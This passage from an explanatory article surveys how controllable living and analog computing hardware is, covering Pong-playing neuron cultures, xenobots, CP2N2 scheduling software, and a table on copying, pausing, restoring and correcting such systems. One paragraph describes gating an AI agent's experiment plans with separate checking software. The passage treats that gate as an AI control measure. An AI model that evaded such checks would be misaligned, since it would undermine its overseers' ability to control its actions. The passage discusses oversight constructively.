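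Nobody can set the strength of each connection in such a culture, so the researchers trained it through feedback. The cells received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random pulses when it missed. This method was based on a theory of how brains work, in which neurons change their activity to make their surroundings more predictable. The average rally got longer within a 20-minute session. Cultures that received no feedback didn't improve, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered.

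Even trained cultures still played poorly and often missed the ball. Their improvement shows up in averages over many sessions. Kagan and colleagues' paper also described the cells as sentient, and in 2023 a group of neuroscientists objected that the experiment didn't justify words like "sentience" and "intelligence". That dispute has little bearing on control, which depends more on whether the cells respond reliably.

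In 2024 Vincent Strong and colleagues at the University of Reading connected the video game Pong to a hydrogel, a soft, water-filled material with no living cells. The hydrogel's accuracy improved by up to 10% as charged particles moved around inside it. A material can therefore get better at Pong without neurons, so an improving score alone doesn't show that a culture of neurons is pursuing a goal.

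Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried to train small clumps of mouse brain tissue to balance a simulated pole on a cart. A learning algorithm chose which training signals to send, and for most of the clumps this worked better than random signals or none. The result independently supports the claim that feedback can train living neurons, but it doesn't replicate the Pong experiment, and much of the follow-up work on Pong comes from Cortical Labs itself. An engineer would also want a method that worked on every clump.

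Cortical Labs sells a computer, the CL1, that contains living human neurons and the equipment to keep them alive for up to six months. A programming interface released in 2026 lets users write Python code that stimulates the cells, records their activity and responds to it in less than a millisecond. The code controls when and where each pulse arrives, but not how the neurons respond. The CL1 has 59 electrodes for several hundred thousand neurons, so users see only a small part of the neurons' activity. Even a culture of 800,000 neurons has only about a hundred-thousandth as many as a human brain.

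### Xenobots

People can also determine what living tissue does by choosing its shape. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues introduced *xenobots*, clusters of frog cells less than a millimetre wide. A computer generated random arrangements of skin and heart muscle, simulated how each would move, and repeatedly varied the best ones. The researchers discarded designs that stopped working if the muscles contracted at slightly different times, since they couldn't control the timing. They assembled some of the remaining designs by hand, and these could crawl along the bottom of a dish. The xenobots lived for about a week.

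These xenobots have no neurons and no stored instructions. Their makers control them mostly by choosing the cells and the shape before building them. To change the behaviour much, the makers have to build a new xenobot.

In 2021 some of the same researchers reported that xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots. This replication lasted only a few generations and depended on people supplying the loose cells, so it is a less serious problem for control than it sounds. Anthrobots, a later version made from human windpipe cells, assemble themselves without a designed shape. Some swim in straight lines and others in circles, although the same procedure produces them all. Most of this research comes from one group of collaborators, so it is weak evidence of how consistent the results would be in other laboratories.

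### Managing mixed hardware

If such hardware becomes more common, one organisation may have to manage digital chips, optical devices and living cells together. *CP2N2* (Fischer, Hariri and Otte, 2026) describes software for this. Each device comes with a machine-readable description of the signals it accepts, how to reset it and when it needs recalibrating. Before a job starts, the software checks the device's latest measurements and reserves the device for one user. If the measurements are too old, the software rejects the job.

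If the connection fails partway through a job, the software records the device's condition as unknown and does not allow another job until it has determined what happened. A digital server could often load a saved version and start again, but neurons that have received half of their training signals are no longer in their starting condition, and there is no saved version to load.

Fischer and colleagues had an AI agent plan experiments on simulated hardware. The agent could choose from a list of approved experiments but couldn't design its own electrical stimulation. Its plans were sometimes inconsistent over 160 decisions, but separate software checked them, and every action that went ahead complied with the rules. This is the same approach as a gate around a language model. They tested it on software models and Cortical Labs' simulator, without living cells. They also assume that each device's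 measurements are correct, which may be hard to ensure when the device is alive and mostly hidden from view.

The table compares five means of control across four kinds of system. The entries for fixed analog devices are inferences from Wright and colleagues' proposal, because no large device of this kind exists yet.

| Means of control | Digital system | Programmable analog system | Fixed physical system | Living system |
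|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Exact | Exact settings, but each chip behaves slightly differently | Exact for digital chips, approximate for analog devices | No exact copies; each new culture grows differently |
| Inspect | Every number is readable, though its meaning may be unclear | Settings are readable, and signals are measurable with some error | The design is readable, but a finished analog device is very hard to examine | Electrodes pick up a small part of the activity |
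| Pause | Can stop and later continue from the same point | Can stop, but may lose signals in progress | Can stop without losing its weights, if someone can reach the switch | Stimulation can stop, but the cells stay active and keep changing |
| Restore | Load an earlier version | Load earlier settings and recalibrate | Clear any rewritable memory; replace the device if it is damaged | No known way to return a culture to an earlier state |
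| Correct | Edit the code or retrain the weights, with possible side effects | Change the settings, perhaps separately for each chip | Use an adapter or an outside filter, or make new hardware | Train the cells further, with uncertain results, or build a new organism |
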